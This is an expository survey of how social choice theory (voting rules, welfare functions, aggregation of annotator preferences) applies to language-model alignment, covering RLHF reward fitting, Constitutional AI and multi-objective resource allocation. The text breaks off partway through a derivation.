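# Social choice in language-model systems: choosing among objectives, writing consensus statements and learning from human feedback

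## Voting rules, welfare functions and how language models learn from human judgments

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' differing views into one decision. It grew out of an 18th-century argument between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, who proposed different ways to pick a winner from a divided electorate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, scholars have still not settled which of them was right. In the 20th century the economist Kenneth Arrow moved the field from comparing particular voting systems to proving results about every possible one.

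Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of their answers, and those people disagree. Because the finished model has only one way of behaving towards a given prompt, something in the training process must combine the conflicting judgments, as a voting rule would, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, find the same pattern in automated auctions and in ranking systems that learn from clicks, where the function that training minimizes also works as an unacknowledged voting rule.

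### Rankings, rules and axioms

A preference ranking is one person's ordering of a set of alternatives from best to worst. The alternatives can be election candidates or a chatbot's possible answers to the same question. Theorists usually assume that a ranking covers every pair of alternatives and is transitive, meaning that someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. An aggregation rule is a function that takes everybody's rankings and returns a winner or a group ranking.

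Even with three people voting on two alternatives, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 such functions, because a rule assigns one of three results (a win for either side or a tie) to each of the eight ways they can vote. To choose among rules, theorists write down axioms, which are properties that a rule ought to have, stated precisely enough that one can prove whether a given rule has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, with two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that handles every combination of votes, counts all voters equally, treats both alternatives alike and responds positively to support (a voter who switches to an alternative never harms it, and breaks a tie in its favour). With three or more alternatives, there is no such agreement on a single rule.

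### Nine people, two winners

Suppose nine people rank three answers, A, B and C. Five rank A over B over C, and the other four rank B over C over A.

Condorcet's approach compares every pair of alternatives. A beats B and C by 5 votes to 4 each, and B beats C by 9 to 0. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, meaning it wins all its two-way contests. Copeland's rule also works when there is no Condorcet winner. It ranks alternatives by the number of contests they win (some versions subtract losses). Here A has two wins, B one and C none.

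The Borda count gives each answer points for its position in each person's ranking. With three answers, a first choice gets 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0. A gets 5 × 2 = 10 points, B gets 5 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 13 and C gets 4 × 1 = 4, so B wins. Adding up each answer's votes in the two-way contests, instead of its victories, gives the same totals: 5 + 5 for A, 4 + 9 for B and 4 + 0 for C. Dividing by the 18 votes that each answer could have won gives the Borda score in the form most useful for machine learning, the average share of people who prefer an answer to a randomly drawn rival. A scores 0.56, B 0.72 and C 0.22.

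The case for A is that more than half the group puts it first. If the group adopted B, a majority would vote to replace it with A, and no other option could win a majority against A.

The case for B starts with the four people who rank A last, since nobody ranks B last. B loses to A by one vote and beats C unanimously, but counting victories ignores the size of those margins. The mathematician Donald Saari has made what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the most persuasive argument for B, using an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters. A beats B by 41 to 40 and also beats C, yet B has 109 Borda points to A's 101. Saari sets aside thirty voters who split evenly among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and three more who split evenly among the reverse rankings, because the opinions within each group cancel out by symmetry. B is ahead among the remaining 48, of whom 28 rank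 B over A over C and 20 rank A over B over C.

Saari's cancellation has no effect on the nine people's votes, because nobody holds the ranking C-A-B and so there is no complete cycle to remove. B's claim in this smaller group depends only on the margins and the point values. If first place earns 1 point, second place earns s and third place earns 0, A gets 5 and B gets 4 + 5s, so A wins whenever s is below one fifth. Borda sets s at one half. Always electing the Condorcet winner has a drawback too. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more alternatives, any rule that elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one will sometimes give voters a better result if they stay home.

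### Unanimity, irrelevant alternatives and clones

Unanimity, which economists call Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers one alternative to another, the group ranking puts it higher. All nine people prefer B to C, and Copeland's rule and the Borda count both put B above C, as unanimity requires. Few people dispute this axiom. The known exceptions are cases where people agree for incompatible reasons, as when two men both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning.

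Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the group's ranking of two alternatives depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count fails it. Let the four supporters of B think again about C and rank B over A over C. None of the nine has changed their view of A against B, yet the totals are now 14 for A, 13 for B and 0 for C, and A wins. (Four people who sincerely held this second ranking could therefore get B elected by pretending to hold the first.)

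Copeland's rule fails the same axiom. Suppose three people rank the alternatives a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Majorities of two to one prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which majority preferences are circular even though each person's ranking is consistent. Each alternative wins one contest, so Copeland's rule ranks them equally. If the third person then moves a above c, a wins two contests and b still wins one. The rule now ranks a above b, although nobody has changed their ranking of those two. Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more alternatives, every rule must violate at least one of a short list of conditions that includes this independence.

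Clones are identical or nearly identical alternatives that every voter ranks next to each other. Independence of clones requires that adding or deleting a clone not affect whether any other alternative wins. B and C are adjacent in all nine rankings, so they can be treated as clones. If C is only a slightly worse wording of B, the group has two answers to choose from, and A beats B by 5 to 4 under any sensible rule. Adding C makes the Borda count elect B, while Copeland's rule elects A with or without C. Parties can occasionally exploit sensitivity to clones in elections, but it matters more with language models because they can produce fifty wordings of the same answer in a minute.

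### Welfare functions

The dispute over A and B turns partly on a fact that the rankings leave out. They show that five people prefer A to B and give no hint of how much. Suppose one could attach to each person and each answer a utility, a positive number for how good that answer is for that person. A welfare function combines the utilities that an alternative gives to everyone into one number, and the group picks the alternative with the highest number. The main welfare functions belong to one family, the p-means. For n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ,

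$$M_p(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1.$$

At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which ranks alternatives in the same order as the utilitarian sum. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the utilities, which ranks them in the same order as Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smallest utility in the group, which is the egalitarian or maximin function that many writers link to the philosopher John Rawls. Lowering p puts more weight on whoever is worst off.

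Here is one set of utilities that fits the nine rankings.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of the five | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Utility for each of the four | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Utilitarian (p = 1), average | 6.44 | 5.44 | 2.33 |
| Nash (p → 0), geometric mean | 4.89 | 5.42 | 1.85 |
| Egalitarian (p → −∞), minimum | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The utilitarian function selects A and the other two select B; the choice switches at a p of about one third. Other utilities fit the same rankings. If the five get 10 from A and 2 from B, while the four get 10 from B, 9 from C and 8 from A, then A wins under all three functions. The ballots are identical in the two cases, so no rule that uses only ballots can reliably match any of these welfare functions.

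Each function also needs its own kind of comparison between people. The sum needs comparable units, so that a gain of 5 means as much for one person as for another, but adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change how the alternatives rank. The minimum needs comparable levels, so that one can tell whether one person under A is worse off than a different person under B. The product still works if one person's units change, because doubling that person's utilities doubles every alternative's product, but it needs a meaningful zero. Arrow wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts his view with that of Amartya Sen, who took Arrow's theorem as evidence that good social decisions need richer information than rankings.

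Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use the utilitarian and Rawlsian functions as a benchmark for an AI system that serves society as a whole and not just its operator. They warn against treating the benchmark as a blueprint, because such a function requires society to have a definite preference between any two options and, in its usual form, leaves out duties that do not reduce to outcomes. As a fallback, they propose a partial ordering, in which the system follows only comparisons that people generally agree on. In the example of the nine people, this ranks B over C but leaves the main question open.

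### From human comparisons to a trained model

Human judgments shape a language model's behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard pipeline in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

1. Developers take a starting model, one that has already learned to predict text and to imitate sample answers. They give it a prompt x and collect two responses, y and y′.
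2. An annotator, a person who judges responses, picks the better of the two. Where annotators rank a longer list, developers usually break the ranking up into pairs.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives every response a score. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers y to y′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a one-point lead means 73% and a two-point lead 88%. Fitting means adjusting r until the recorded choices are as probable as the model can make them.
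4. Developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores, subject to a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Write π for the policy, the probability distribution over responses that the model produces for a prompt, and π_base for the policy of the starting model. The last step then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\right).$$

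The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has moved from π_base, and a larger β reduces the penalty for moving. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each response y would be proportional to π_base(y) · e^(βr(y)).

Step 3 combines the annotators' separate verdicts. If the nine people compare only A and B, and five prefer A, the fitting procedure receives five records for A and four for B, with no names attached. The best fit scores A ln(5/4), or about 0.22 points, above B. The result would be the same if one person had made all nine comparisons and picked A five times, or 56% of the time. Step 4 combines no further verdicts, but it can amplify the majority's preference. If the starting model gave A and B equal probability and no other answer was possible, the trained model would choose A 56% of the time at β = 1 and about 90% of the time at β = 10.

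When C is included and annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores, with B first. Many developers, however, have several annotators judge the same pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the procedure into Copeland's rule. A wins under that rule, so a step that engineers regard as cleaning up noisy labels would decide the outcome for these nine people.

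Treating disagreement as noise is reasonable for some questions, such as whether a piece of code runs. Condorcet proved that if voters judge a matter of fact independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If nine such annotators are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 73% of the time. But when four people put A last because they hold different values from the other five, there may be no error to average away, and the majority label discards their judgments.

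A single comparison is an imperfect vote. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, notes that tired annotators may choose differently from rested ones. It also separates private preferences from "nosy" ones, which concern what other people receive. An annotator who rejects instructions for building a bomb is probably expressing a nosy preference, and treating every choice as a utility mixes the two kinds.

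A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The merging of judgments then happens in the language model's own loss function, which training minimizes.

### Training from written principles

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that replaces part of the annotators' work with a written list of principles, called a constitution. In the first stage of the original version, a model writes an answer, critiques it against one principle and revises it, and developers train the model to imitate the revisions. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of responses, each time under a principle drawn at random from the list. Developers train a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then carry out step 4 of RLHF as before.

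Judgments are combined in two places here. First, people must agree on what goes into the constitution before any training begins, and Halpern and colleagues add that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict. Second, training combines the verdicts from randomly drawn principles. A principle about frankness may favour one response and a principle about kindness the other. The reward model is trained on both verdicts, with no record of which principle produced each, and fits a compromise between them, so a principle's influence depends on how often it is drawn. A principle listed in three wordings is drawn three times as often, which is the clone problem again, with principles in place of answers.

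Combining moral principles is a different task from combining people's judgments, even though the same arithmetic can do both. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik call combining principles moral aggregation and combining people's judgments social aggregation. They observe that work on aligning AI with human values tends to do social aggregation, often implicitly. The distinction matters because annotators, unlike principles, can have a complaint about being outvoted.

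### Early proposals

Proposals to apply social choice to AI predate today's chatbots. In 2017 Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues asked, in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, whether systems that face moral decisions must rely on ad hoc rules, and discussed more general approaches, including learning from people's moral judgments. Conitzer (2023), in slides for a school on computational social choice, lists the concern that people will predictably disagree in these judgments, which opens new questions for social choice theory. Seth Baum (2020), in a paper that *AI & Society* had accepted in September 2017, was more sceptical. He argued that society has no single ethical view for a machine to adopt, because the result depends on whose views count, how designers identify them and how they combine them. Korinek and Balwit refer readers to the philosopher Iason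 Gabriel's 2020 paper on values and alignment for a choice that comes before combining views, which is whether a system should follow people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. Gabriel suggested looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. By 2024 Conitzer and a larger group of co-authors were arguing for the use of social choice theory in RLHF.

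## Choosing among competing objectives by treating each objective as a voter

A single user can have conflicting objectives, such as helping the poorest people on a list and helping the oldest. Social choice theory also applies here if we treat each objective as a voter and each possible solution as a candidate. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) builds the Social Choice Language Model on this idea. A language model writes candidate solutions, a separate component scores each one against every objective, and a welfare function chosen by the user picks the winner.

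### Generator, scorer and selection

The test case comes from ARMMAN, a non-profit in India that sends mothers weekly automated voice messages about health. Some mothers stop listening, and health workers can phone a limited number each week to encourage them to start again. Verma and colleagues model each mother's engagement as either high or low each week, and a call changes her chance of high engagement. This is a restless multi-armed bandit, a standard model for sharing scarce resources among many separate cases. A planning algorithm estimates how much reward a call to each mother would add, and the mothers with the highest estimates get the calls. By default, the reward is one point for each week of high engagement. A health worker can change the reward function, and therefore who gets a call, by typing a request such as "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries".

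The generator is a language model that turns this request into reward functions, four at a time, each a line of Python code. The system simulates the calls that each function would lead to and tabulates the resulting engagement by age, income and education. The language model then reads the tables and picks the function that best fits the request, and the system adds that function to the prompt for the next four. Five rounds produce 20 candidates.

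The scorer rates all 20 candidates against each clause separately. In the simulation version, the system first obtains a reward function for that clause alone, then measures the reward a candidate's calls produce as a percentage change from the default planner. In a version that needs less computation, a language model rates how well each candidate fits the clause on a scale from 1 to 5.

Selection applies one of the p-means to the scores. Suppose three candidates have the following scores on two clauses.

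| Scores | Sum (utilitarian) | Product (Nash) | Minimum (egalitarian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| (6, 4) | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| (4.5, 4.5) | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

The utilitarian rule selects the first candidate, Nash the second and the egalitarian rule the third. The second candidate wins at every p between about −4.7 and 0.77. All three are on the Pareto front, meaning no other available candidate beats them on one clause while at least matching them on the other. A candidate with scores of (4, 4) would be off the front, and none of the three rules would select it here.

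### The maternal-health experiment

Verma and colleagues compared their system with an earlier one, the Decision-Language Model, in which the language model also makes the final choice. They plotted the candidates' scores and found that the earlier system picked functions from very different parts of the Pareto front, and sometimes functions that were not on it.

The main test used anonymized ARMMAN records from January 2022. Each instance covered 2,100 people over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week. The records show how engagement changes when nobody calls, but calls were too rare to estimate their effect reliably. The researchers therefore generated the effect artificially, under three assumptions about how strongly age, income and education influence it. They drew five instances for each assumption. On each instance they ran 12 two-part requests, such as one for mothers with high age and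 low income. The language model was Google's Gemini Pro.

The measure of success was the percentage change in engagement for each of the two favoured groups, compared with the default planner. The two changes added up to 6.2% under the Decision-Language Model. Under the new system with the simulation scorer, they added up to 21.5% with the utilitarian rule, 20.6% with Nash and 11.5% with the egalitarian rule. The group that did worse lost 5.3% under the Decision-Language Model and gained about 2% under each of the new system's three rules.

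So the egalitarian rule gave up about half of the combined gain and, on this measure, did no more for the worse-off group than the utilitarian rule did (2.1% against 2.2%). This is likely because the scorer used its own reward function for each clause, while the evaluation counted only people in the most extreme bracket of each feature. When Verma and colleagues counted the two most extreme brackets instead, the worse-off group gained 0.3% under the egalitarian rule and lost 1.2% under the utilitarian rule. With three brackets, every method left the favoured groups worse off in total than the default planner did, by 3.4% for the utilitarian rule and 8.7% for the earlier system. The new system still did better than the earlier one, but whether it helped the people in the request depends on how "high" and "low" are defined.

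Most of the improvement seems to come from the simulated scores. When a language model did the scoring instead, the utilitarian rule achieved 8.7%, close to the earlier system's 6.2%, and the worse-off group lost 6.5%. The Nash rule fell to −0.7%.

The advantage was clearest when the request covered side effects. Favouring one group can move calls away from people the request doesn't mention. For example, a preference for low incomes reduced engagement among highly educated mothers. For every feature that a request left out, Verma and colleagues added a clause asking that engagement keep its usual distribution across that feature. They measured departures with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the amount of engagement that has to move multiplied by how far it has to go. They tested this on the 12 two-part requests and six single ones, using the utilitarian rule and the simulation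 scorer.

| Who chooses, and from what request | Summed gain for favoured groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, priorities only | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model, with side-effect clauses | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Welfare function, priorities only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Welfare function, with side-effect clauses | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Given the longer request, the language model lost the gain and barely reduced the shift, while the welfare function kept the gain and cut the shift by two thirds. The rise from 13.1% to 15.4% probably reflects chance and the mismatch in measures. It should not be credited to the extra clauses, because adding goals cannot raise the best attainable value of the original one.

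Favouring a group also reduced total engagement, by 5.4% relative to the default when the request contained only priorities. Adding a clause that asked for high total engagement reduced that loss to 3.9%, but also cut the favoured groups' gain from 13.1% to 8.9%.

All of these results come from simulation, and ARMMAN did not put the system into use. The scorer and the evaluation shared one model of how mothers respond to calls, so the experiment could not detect an error in that model.

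### Noisy scores and rescaled scores

Verma and colleagues bound the welfare lost when scores are inaccurate. If every measured score is between α and 1/α times the true score, for some α between 0 and 1, then the selected candidate's true welfare is at least α² times that of the best candidate. The proof relies on the fact that multiplying every score by a positive constant multiplies a p-mean by the same constant, and raising a score never lowers it. Measured welfare is therefore also between α and 1/α times true welfare. The selected candidate's true welfare is at least α times its measured welfare, which is at least as high as the measured welfare of the truly best candidate. That in turn is at least α times the best candidate's true welfare, so the combined factor is α².

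At α = 0.9 the limit is 19%. Errors can come close to this limit. For example, if the best candidate has a true welfare of 100 but is measured at 90, a rival with a true welfare of 81 can also be measured at 90 and tie with it.

The guarantee covers the numbers that go into the welfare function, which for some clauses are rescaled scores. Scores for side effects and total engagement have different units from the rest, so the system rescales them, giving the worst candidate in the pool 0 and the best 1. If a pool has only two candidates, with totals of 100 and 101, their rescaled scores are 0 and 1, and an error of 1% can reverse them.

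Rescaling also makes the result depend on which other candidates are in the pool. If X scores (10, 4) and Y scores (6, 6), their raw sums are 14 and 12, but after rescaling the two candidates tie.

| Pool | X after rescaling | Y after rescaling | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | tie |
| X, Y and (6, 0) | (1, 0.67) | (0, 1) | X |
| X, Y and (0, 4) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 1) | Y |

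X and Y each do at least as well as both added candidates on every clause, yet adding one candidate makes X win and adding the other makes Y win. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The violation matters when the pool is whatever a language model happened to write, because one poor function among the 20 can determine which of two good ones wins.

The scores have to be scaled in some way, because a welfare function needs scores that are comparable across objectives, just as it needs utilities that are comparable across people. According to a table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), the p-means between the sum and the minimum all require scores on a ratio scale, which has a meaningful zero.

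A fixed reference point avoids the dependence on the pool. For clauses that favour a group, the simulation scorer uses the default planner as this reference. But the percentage change from the reference can be negative, and two losses of 5% multiply to a positive number, so the Nash rule makes sense only among candidates that leave both groups better off.

### Whether objectives have claims

The arguments for these rules, especially the egalitarian one, are about people, who can complain about a bad result, while clauses cannot. The clause "Prioritize older mothers" at least represents real women, though the egalitarian rule gives it the same protection whether there are ten of them or a thousand. "Keep the distribution by education as it was" doesn't represent any particular people.

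In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) train agents to treat their objectives fairly. Two of their three test domains show the limits of comparing objectives to voters. In one, the objectives are gold, gems and stones scattered on a grid, and a fair agent collects all three evenly, although a stone is worth less than half as much as either of the others. Leaving stones uncollected does not treat them unfairly. In the other, the objectives are the populations of sea otters and of the abalone they eat, both at risk of extinction. Balance is a sensible goal there, because more otters do not make up for the loss of the last abalone.

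Unanimity still makes sense when the voters are objectives instead of people, because if one solution is better on every objective, choosing another is a waste. But objectives, unlike people, need not be treated equally. A user may care about one clause three times as much as another, so Verma and colleagues let the user attach weights. For a single user, the choice between the sum and the product is best understood as expressing the user's own view of whether early progress on a goal matters more than later progress.

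Objectives can also overlap, unlike separate people. A mother who is both poor and old falls under both clauses of the request. The wording allows a reward function that adds one term per clause, so that a week of high engagement from her counts double. It also allows one that multiplies the terms, so that only mothers who meet both conditions count.

Overlap between whole clauses, such as the repeated principles in Constitutional AI, also shifts the result. If the second clause in the three-candidate example appears twice, the sums become 12, 14 and 13.5, and the utilitarian winner changes from the first candidate to the second. If it appears three times, the Nash winner changes from the second to the third. An exact duplicate never changes the minimum, so the egalitarian rule has a practical advantage when nobody has checked the clauses for repetition.

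### Harsanyi's case for weighted sums

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if two conditions hold. The first is that each person, and the group as a whole, ranks risky prospects according to the axioms of expected-utility theory. The second is that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on this theorem to justify a utilitarian objective.

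A coin flip shows what the theorem excludes. Suppose the possible outcomes for two people are (10, 1), (1, 10) and (4.5, 4.5). The egalitarian rule ranks both lopsided outcomes below the even one. A fair coin flip between the lopsided outcomes gives each person 5.5 on average, so an egalitarian who looks at averages prefers the flip to the even outcome. But however the coin lands, this egalitarian then prefers the even outcome, which violates the expected-utility axioms. An egalitarian who looks only at final results values the flip at 1 and avoids this violation, but must refuse a gamble that both people want. The sum avoids both problems because it values the flip and each lopsided outcome at 11, and the even outcome at 9.

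Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that researchers who train agents on several objectives usually average the results before applying the welfare function if a policy will run many times. If only a single run matters, they usually apply the function to each run.

The main question is whether a fair chance has value in itself. Someone who thinks it is fairer to toss a coin for an indivisible good than to hand it to one person rejects one of Harsanyi's axioms. Siddique and colleagues in effect take that side. They prove that under a concave welfare function, which favours even distributions, some randomized policy does at least as well as every deterministic policy, and they treat the improvement as a gain in fairness. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't settle how much weight each objective should get.

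### When the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that fixed weights fail without this assumption. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

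If the robot always splits the cake, each of them expects 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot follow it. With weight r on Alice, giving her the cake is worth 30r, splitting it is worth 20 and giving it to Bob is worth 30(1 − r). The robot therefore splits the cake whenever r is between one third and two thirds, whatever the colour, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same person. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, but no way of breaking the tie gives both people 27.

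Critch and Russell prove that when a plan cannot be changed to benefit one party without hurting the other, it follows a different formula from Harsanyi's. The robot evaluates each action for Alice using Alice's beliefs and for Bob using Bob's. It then multiplies each person's weight by the probability that the person had assigned to what the robot has since observed. If the initial weights are equal, observing a red cake gives Alice 90% of the total weight. That is above two thirds, so she gets the cake. If both hold the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal and the weights stay in their initial ratio, as in Harsanyi's formula.

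The plan is effectively a bet, and it beats splitting the cake only in Alice's and Bob's expectations. Whatever the colour, the robot's plan produces a total utility of 30, while the split produces 40. Like the duellists who each overestimate their chances, Alice and Bob agree for incompatible reasons, so someone who respects only well-founded agreement can reasonably prefer the split. The theorem also assumes that the two know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The loser has to accept the result, and a party whose predictions keep failing as observations accumulate loses nearly all influence.

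The Social Choice Language Model avoids this problem because it scores every clause with the same simulator, which amounts to giving all the voters the same beliefs. The problem would return if several health workers each contributed a clause and disagreed about who benefits from a call.

### Who picks the welfare function

In the Social Choice Language Model, the person who types the request also selects the welfare function. The mothers who gain or lose calls have no part in either decision. Several groups have worked on making the choice of welfare function easier or better informed.

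Kim and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Verma's, measure how much the choice of p matters. They compute a portfolio, which is a small set of policies such that for every p from minus infinity to 1, some policy in the set achieves at least a share α of the best possible welfare. In the three-candidate example, (6, 4) alone is a portfolio with an α of about 0.89, because its average is 5 when the best possible is 5.5, and its minimum is 4 when the best possible is 4.5.

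Their algorithm finds the best policy at a very low p, then searches for a higher p up to which that policy still achieves at least α times the best possible welfare. It finds the best policy at that higher p and repeats the process until p reaches 1. The p-mean of a given set of scores never falls as p rises, so if a policy's welfare at the lower end of an interval is at least α times the best welfare at the upper end, the policy meets the α threshold everywhere in between. The search takes few steps because it only has to check the ends of each interval.

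In the ARMMAN setting, a single policy reached 92% of the optimum at every p, and a portfolio of two reached 98%. In a simulated taxi service with four routes, a single policy reached only 66%, and a portfolio of three reached 97%. The exact value of p therefore matters little to a manager at ARMMAN who is concerned with total welfare. It might still matter to individual mothers, since the policies in a three-policy portfolio for the same programme affected age and education groups differently.

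Past decisions are another guide. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a policymaker's welfare function can be recovered from their choices. In the running example, if both clauses count equally, someone who prefers (6, 4) to (10, 1) has a p below 0.77, and someone who also prefers (6, 4) to (4.5, 4.5) has a p above −4.7. If the weights are unknown, the same choices also fit a plain utilitarian who gives the first clause a weight of 0.3. More data can separate these two explanations. The paper proves that the number of comparisons needed grows with log d for d people when the weights are known, and with d log d when they are not.

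The researchers tested their method on utilities that an earlier project had estimated for 18 people involved in an American food-donation service. They chose a value of p and a set of weights, generated noisy judgments from them and checked whether the algorithm could recover them. It recovered the weights more accurately with more data and less noise, but p was harder to recover when it was negative. Because the researchers generated the judgments from a p-mean, the test doesn't show whether real officials' decisions follow one. The method also assumes the utilities are known, and a function learned from past decisions will reproduce any unfairness in those decisions.

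### Offering a short list

A decision-maker can also choose from a few good alternatives without using a welfare function. The Pareto front is often too large to read through, so the alternatives must be a sample of it. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2025) treats picking this sample as an election in which solutions are the candidates, objectives are the voters and several candidates win. Unlike the Social Choice Language Model, it aims for winners that represent the candidates rather than satisfy the voters, and it uses the voters only to measure how similar two candidates are.

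Boehmer and Wittmann compare three measures, all based on the differences between two solutions' scores, added up across objectives. Uniformity is the distance between the two closest solutions on the list, and should be large. Coverage is the largest distance from any solution to the nearest one on the list, and should be small. Directed coverage, which they introduce, is like coverage but counts only the objectives on which an omitted solution scores better than the listed solution standing in for it, because nothing is lost where the listed solution scores better.

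The three measures give different results even in the running example. For a list of one, coverage selects (6, 4), which is within 7 points of the others. Directed coverage selects (10, 1), because the others beat it by at most 3.5 points, while (10, 1) beats (6, 4) by 4. For a list of two, uniformity selects (10, 1) and (4.5, 4.5).

Boehmer and Wittmann test the measures against five axioms, and each measure fails at least three.

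| Axiom | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a listed solution never removes it | no | no | yes |
| Splitting a solution into two near-copies never changes the list | yes | no | no |
| Making an extreme listed solution more extreme never removes it | yes | no | no |
| A solution that clearly outperforms all others is on the list | no | no | yes |
| A solution far from all others is on the list | no | yes | no |

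Failing the first axiom is hard to defend, and the two established measures fail it. Whether the other axioms matter depends on what the list is for. On 19 benchmark problems, lists chosen for uniformity or coverage were typically more than 50% worse than the best list when judged by directed coverage. The average quality of the listed solutions differed much less, usually by a few per cent. The choice of measure therefore strongly affects which trade-offs a decision-maker sees. The scaling problem also remains, because the distances add points on one objective to points on another.

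### Training for many trade-offs at once

Developers can build the welfare function into training instead of selecting from finished solutions. Siddique and colleagues use the generalized Gini function, which sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest score the largest weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the three candidates in the running example get 2.8, 4.4 and 4.5, so the even candidate wins. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the middle candidate wins.

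They show that a fair agent must take into account what it has already earned on each objective. Suppose it has 10 points on the first objective and none on the second, and can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). If it considers only the next step, a Gini function with weights of 0.8 on the lower score and 0.2 on the higher values these options at 2 and 5, so it chooses (5, 5). If it includes its earlier points, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), worth 10 and 7, so (0, 10) is fairer. In the three simulated domains, agents trained this way achieved higher Gini scores than existing methods. This is unsurprising because the existing methods did not optimize that score, but the new agents also covered about as wide a range of trade-offs.

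Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, apply a related idea to language models. They train one model, based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to follow any weighting of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour given in its prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. The training reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The method is egalitarian in how it chooses the weightings it trains on, because a second algorithm keeps shifting training towards those on which the model currently performs worst. This algorithm compares responses by their approximate rank within a batch, so that an objective with large reward values doesn't dominate the choice. The model still trains on raw rewards, so the meaning of "80% harmless" depends on the units the reward models use.

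In Lee and colleagues' main comparison, between harmlessness and helpfulness, training with their method took about 9 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 102 hours to train 11 separate models, one for each weighting. They also report that their method covered the trade-offs best on all three pairs of objectives they tested.

This approach moves the choice of weights from the developer to whoever writes the prompt. That suits a choice between helpfulness and humour, which mostly affects the user. But harmlessness largely protects other people, so a user who sets its weight to zero is deciding for them.

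## The voting rule hidden in reward-model training

A developer who trains on several objectives has to choose weights or a welfare function to combine them. When annotators disagree, the standard pipeline settles the disagreement by fitting the reward model, with no step at which anyone makes such a choice. If the data are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score, the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda scores.

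### Why the best fit follows the Borda order

Fix one prompt. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer response y to response z, with a tie counting as half. Let D be the distribution from which developers draw the responses that annotators compare. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding the scores r that minimize

$$L(r)=-\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\left[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\right],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

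Here σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the model's estimate of the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to choices that they often make.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At a minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score must be zero. For the score of y, that derivative is D(y) times the average, over rivals z drawn from D, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z). So at the minimum

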